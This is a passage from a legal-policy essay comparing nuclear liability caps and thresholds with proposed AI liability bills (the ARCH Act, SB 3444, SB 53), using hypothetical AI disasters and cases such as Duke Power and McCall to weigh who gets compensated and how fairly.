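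Nuclear law also keeps some claimants out of the fund to protect others. The U.S. Code excludes from public liability workers' compensation claims by employees at the site and claims for damage to on-site property used in the licensed activity. An AI statute could treat a business that installs an agent the same way. If the electric utility had installed the agent and owned $6 billion of the damaged property, excluding that equipment would reduce the claims to $8 billion. The cap would no longer limit payment, so the other property owners would be paid in full. The utility would have to rely on its contract with the developer and its own insurance, which might not cover damage caused by AI. That is harsh if the utility did nothing wrong, but it could at least have prepared for the risk.

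Mental harm is harder to classify because the wording is less clear. Suppose a companion chatbot (a model designed for conversation and emotional support) leaves 3,000 users with severe delusions, and 40 of them kill themselves within a year. Forty deaths are below all three death thresholds. The ARCH Act also covers "substantial physical injury or illness" to 500 people, but "physical" might apply only to "injury" or also to "illness". If the 3,000 psychiatric diagnoses count as illness, the threshold is easily met and the suicides would probably be covered too. If they don't, the 40 families have to prove negligence. SB 3444 and SB 53 refer to "serious injury" without mentioning mental harm, and this case probably wouldn't meet their hazard conditions anyway.

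The usual reason for excluding mental harm is that a large accident frightens far more people than it injures. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found claims for mental suffering extremely difficult to estimate. If 2 million people in the blackout area each claimed $2,000 for a night of fear, their claims would add $4 billion. But this argument applies to ordinary fear, and a legislature could still include psychiatric illness that has been diagnosed and treated for a minimum period. Excluding mental illness would leave out what may be the most direct way for a chatbot to hurt someone.

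The nuclear definition covers harm abroad as long as the occurrence is in the United States. Suppose the bioweapon attack takes place in Lisbon, using weights that a California company published. The victims in Portugal can claim only if the publication, rather than the attack, counts as the occurrence.

The ARCH Act is much broader. It applies if the harm affected a state resident, if it happened partly in the state, or if the model was accessible there. A popular model is accessible everywhere, so the families in Lisbon could apparently sue in any state that passed the bill. The threshold of 100 deaths also includes people who live outside the state, so a single resident's family could rely on 99 deaths elsewhere. SB 3444 and SB 53 do not specify where the harm has to happen.

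If claims exceed the cap, including foreign victims reduces what American victims receive. Excluding them may not protect the developer, though, because a Portuguese court could apply its own law and ignore an American cap. A developer with assets in Europe might then have to pay capped damages in the United States and unlimited damages abroad. Foreign victims of an event covered by SB 3444 might even have recovered more than Illinois residents, whose courts would have had to respect the bill's immunity.

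### The fairness objection

Suppose two families each lose a father because an AI model recommended the wrong dose. The first father was one of 180 people killed over 14 months by errors from a widely used model. The second was one of 80 killed by errors from another developer's less popular model. Under the ARCH Act, the first family can use strict liability, but the second has to look for another legal ground. Their losses are the same, and the developers may have been equally careless.

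A cap has the opposite effect, because victims receive less when more people are harmed. A workshop owner in the grid attack would be paid in full if property claims totaled $9 billion, but would receive only 71 cents on the dollar if they totaled $14 billion. In both cases, a victim's payment depends on how much harm other people suffered.

Neighbors of the Duke Power plants made a version of this objection in the 1970s. They alleged that under the cap, victims of a serious accident would recover about 2.5 percent of their losses, and they complained that the cap stayed the same however many people were injured. A federal trial court sided with them in 1977, holding that the cap irrationally placed the cost of nuclear accidents on only a few citizens, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977).

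The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It called the complaint about the fixed ceiling a "thinly disguised version" of the argument that $560 million was too little, and conceded that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. The neighbors had no constitutional right to keep the common law unchanged, and the Court thought they had received a reasonable substitute: a guaranteed fund, payment without proof of fault, and a promise that Congress would consider further help.

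The Court was partly right about the ceiling. A $15 billion cap would cover every victim of the grid attack and end the unequal treatment. But the decision also depended on evidence that claims above the limit were extremely unlikely. A 1975 NRC study estimated the chance of an accident with about $14 billion of property damage at around one in a billion per reactor per year. The Environmental Protection Agency criticized the study, but Congress at least had an estimate to debate, and nobody has a comparable one for an AI attack on a power grid.

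The promise of help from Congress is also less reassuring because that help can take years. The Court pointed to the relief that Congress gave victims of the 1947 fertilizer explosion in Texas City, but Congress didn't pass that law until 1955.

State courts have sometimes been more receptive to the objection. Michelle McCall died in 2006 after Air Force doctors treated her during the birth of her son. A federal court valued her survivors' noneconomic losses, such as grief, at $2 million, but Florida law capped them at $500,000 per claimant and $1 million in total. Florida's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2014. According to ABA Journal's *Constitutional Law*, Justice Lewis objected to the "unfair and illogical burdens" it imposed when one death left several claimants. Two survivors could receive $500,000 each, but five would receive only $200,000 each. The cap did not apply to the survivors'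 economic losses, which Justia's *Estate of McCall v. United States* puts at $980,462.

Justice Lewis's reasoning fits a per-incident AI cap closely, but two differences weaken the comparison. Florida's limit reduced what survivors could win without making it easier to win, whereas the nuclear cap came with a fund and a lighter burden of proof. State constitutions also don't bind Congress, so the Florida decision would be a greater threat to a state cap than to a federal one. SB 3444 would have been at particular risk in Illinois. Midpage's *Estate of Michelle Evette McCall v. United States* (2014) notes that in 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a limit on noneconomic damages because it discriminated against severely injured people. SB 3444 would have gone further than that limit by removing such people's whole claim against the developer.

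None of these cases involved a threshold that gives victims more help when more people are hurt. The best defense of such a threshold is that large disasters are the ones that bankrupt developers. Eighty families with claims of $5 million each need $400 million, which a large developer could probably pay without a special fund, while 20,000 such families would need $100 billion. That is a good reason to open the fund only after a large disaster, but not a reason to make the 80 families prove negligence. They may even need strict liability more, because 80 similar deaths are harder to trace to a faulty model than 180.

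A defender could add that the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as filing deadlines, and that strict liability for every small error would flood the special regime with minor claims. This argument is persuasive for a $300 theft but much less so for a death. The legislature could keep out minor claims by setting a minimum loss for each person instead of for the whole event.

The unfairness of the cap is easier to reduce. If the fund paid for deaths before property in the grid attack, the 60 families would receive their full $300 million and the property owners would share the remaining $9.7 billion. Each family would get $5 million instead of about $3.5 million, while a factory owner with a $10 million loss would receive only about $64,000 less. This priority would help less in the bioweapon attack, where almost all the claims are for deaths. If that attack had killed 4,000 people instead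 of 900, each family would receive half of its loss even with the priority.
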